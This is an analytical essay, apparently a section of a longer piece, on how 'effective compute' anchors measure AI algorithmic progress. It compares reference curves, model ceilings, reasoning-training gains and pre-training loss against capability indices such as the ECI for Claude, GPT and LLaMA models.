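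Suppose a new way of building AI produced a model whose general ability no model of the old kind could match with any amount of compute. Defenders of effective compute can say that the definition still works, because effective compute is the amount the old recipe would need to match the new model, and in this case no amount would be enough. They can add that this is a rare extreme, and that for most improvements in broad ability the amount is finite and useful to know.

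Critics can reply that the unit then fails in the cases people care about most. If the ceiling is 154, scores of 155 and 174 both have no compute equivalent, so the difference between them can be measured on the capability scale but not in compute. Compute equivalents for scores just below the ceiling are finite but not much more useful, because they mostly reflect how close the old recipe is to its limit.

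A new recipe can make the unit misleading even when there is no ceiling. Suppose that each doubling of compute under the new recipe adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase did under the old one. The new curve is then ten times as steep. An advance equivalent to a ten-billionfold increase in compute on the old curve is equivalent to only a tenfold increase on the new one. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster's idea of how much had changed would depend heavily on which one they heard.

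Of these objections, the ceiling depends least on the capability scale. Stretching the scale unevenly moves the scores and the ceiling together, so a score above the ceiling stays above it. But whether the reference line is straight depends on the distances between scores, which come partly from the logistic formula. A finite compute estimate from a straight line is therefore no evidence that the old recipe could have reached the score.

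#### Whether a newer anchor helps

Every current score can be converted again if the anchor is a model trained with the new recipe. With GPT-5 as the anchor and the same slope of 4.8 points, the best LLaMA 2 score has a compute equivalent of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Meta used 23 times as much. The compute equivalent doesn't depend on whether LLaMA 2 had a ceiling, because it is only the compute the new recipe needs to reach a score that both recipes can reach.

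At GPT-5's score, the advantage of the new recipe is also 23-fold if the LLaMA 2 line is straight. If the line levels off at a ceiling of 154, the advantage is 2.7 million-fold. If the ceiling is below 150, the advantage is undefined, because no amount of compute would bring a LLaMA 2 model to GPT-5's score. OpenAI could check the comparison at LLaMA 2's level by training one small model, but checking it at GPT-5's level would mean scaling up LLaMA 2 to a size that nobody would pay for.

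A newer reference model makes it possible to compare current models, but it also hides the break where the old recipe reached its limit. If the chain of reference models switches to the new recipe in time, the growth factor for that year looks ordinary. It is better to report the efficiency gain at a score both recipes reach, and to state separately whether there is any reason to think the old recipe could have scored higher.

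### What reasoning training adds

The shift to reasoning models is the recent change that comes closest to a new paradigm. Developers make these models by applying reinforcement learning to pre-trained models, rewarding them for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that a model without reasoning training would have needed about ten times as much pre-training compute to reach a reasoning model's benchmark scores. Their estimate uses ordinary chat models as the reference, so it has the same weakness as the other compute equivalents. It assumes that those models would have kept improving with compute up to the reasoning models' level.

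On the LLaMA slopes, a tenfold gain corresponds to 6.6 to 11 ECI points. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1 score 1.77 and 2.28 on the 2025 paper's scale, a difference of about 12 ECI points. That difference corresponds to 13 times as much compute on the LLaMA 2 slope and 70 times on the LLaMA 3.1 slope. A tenfold gain may therefore be too low an estimate for o1, unless part of its lead came from better pre-training, which data that OpenAI released in November 2026 make unlikely.

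### Equal loss, unequal scores

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of the training data, measured after pre-training. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve and comparisons between loss and capability.

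oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's figures. The table sets them beside the scores from the 2025 paper.

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | Nearly equal | 133 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | 2.22 |
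| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

Anthropic's index is an in-house version of Epoch AI's that relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable. But the gaps between models are similar in both. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's index rises by 10 points and the 2025 paper's score rises by the equivalent of 9.8.

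The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so a Claude model's loss can't go on the same scale as a GPT model's. Unless companies agree on a shared test set, a loss anchor can serve only one developer.

Even within one company, the two kinds of anchor assign very different compute equivalents:

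| Change of model | Anchor defined on loss | Index, LLaMA 2 slope | Index, LLaMA 3.1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | About 1× | 7.8× | 30× |
| GPT-4o to o1 | About 1× | 13× | 70× |
| GPT-4.5 to o3 | 0.4× to 0.7× | 8.2× | 33× |

The loss figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are illustrative. They are based on the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern Transformer, and they assume that the irreducible part of OpenAI's loss is between 0 and 0.6. Which model has the higher compute equivalent on each measure doesn't depend on those assumptions. GPT-4.5 has the higher one on any loss curve that falls with compute, because its loss is lower, while o3 has the higher one on any index curve that rises with compute, because its score is higher.

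Changing the reference models never changes the order of compute equivalents if the capability measure stays the same. Replacing the index with loss can reverse that order, and no choice of slope restores the original one.

#### Which measure to convert

Pachocki argues for using loss because training a model to predict text well creates its intelligence, and the other methods mostly harness it. If so, GPT-4o and o1 have about the same underlying ability, and o1 uses it better. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, although it is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

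For a compute anchor, the measures suit different questions, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. Loss is the better measure of how much pre-training methods have improved, because it excludes gains from post-training, while the index is needed to measure what a finished system can do. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that OpenAI's figure measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

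Outsiders can't build the loss anchor yet. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP. For models trained with one recipe, that plot would be the reference curve.

### Two dates for one acceleration

The choice of measure also changes when progress seems to have sped up. On the ECI, the break came in April 2024, which Epoch AI notes was roughly when reasoning models rose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a break in OpenAI's loss nearly two years later. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

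The loss series and the capability series break at different times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits OpenAI's progress over that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. The ECI and a similar index from METR have no break in 2026 to match the one in loss, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat.

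Converting the fall in loss to compute runs into the ceiling problem again, because the loss curve has a floor and OpenAI hasn't published it. With the same exponent of 0.093 and a loss of 0.8, the new rate of improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 8 each year if the floor is zero, but by about 4,400 if the floor is 0.6.

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so a real improvement could leave the loss per token unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Neither problem could explain why o1 and o3 score so far above GPT-4o, but either could affect the shape of the trend.

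Open-weight models provide a rough estimate of how much a loss anchor leaves out. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the ECI scores of open reasoning models with equal base-model perplexity rise 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other pre-training data. If compute equivalents on an index grew 16-fold a year, a loss anchor would miss a factor of about four, which is 52% of the growth in log terms. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

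### What an anchor has to specify

An anchor needs to specify whether its models have gone through post-training, because the same model family gives different reference curves with and without it. If the curve runs through LLaMA 2 models without reasoning training, a later model's multiplier includes everything that reasoning added. Giving the LLaMA 2 models modern reasoning training first would remove much of that gain from the multiplier, and might remove some of the ceiling too. The edge that Zhang and colleagues fitted already includes some post-training gains, since it follows the best post-trained versions of each base model.

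Reasoning effort changes a model's index score, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not its loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. When a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest for their index, which tends to favor models tested at many settings.

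The compute total also has to match the question. Suppose a model has a compute equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP, and its developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Its multiplier is 20 if only pre-training counts and about 14 if both do. If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, a series of multipliers based on pre-training alone will rise even when methods don't improve. Epoch AI says that existing efficiency estimates don't fully capture post-training because developers publish too little about its compute. Neither total should include the compute used to answer questions, which recurs with every answer, so the effort setting has to appear beside the multiplier.

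A usable statement about GPT-5 would be: "At high reasoning effort, GPT-5's ECI score corresponds to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute. This estimate comes from a straight line with a slope of 4.8 points through LLaMA 2 models without reasoning training. The line is extended to 1,800 times the compute of the largest of these models, assuming that the amount of training text grows with the size of the network."
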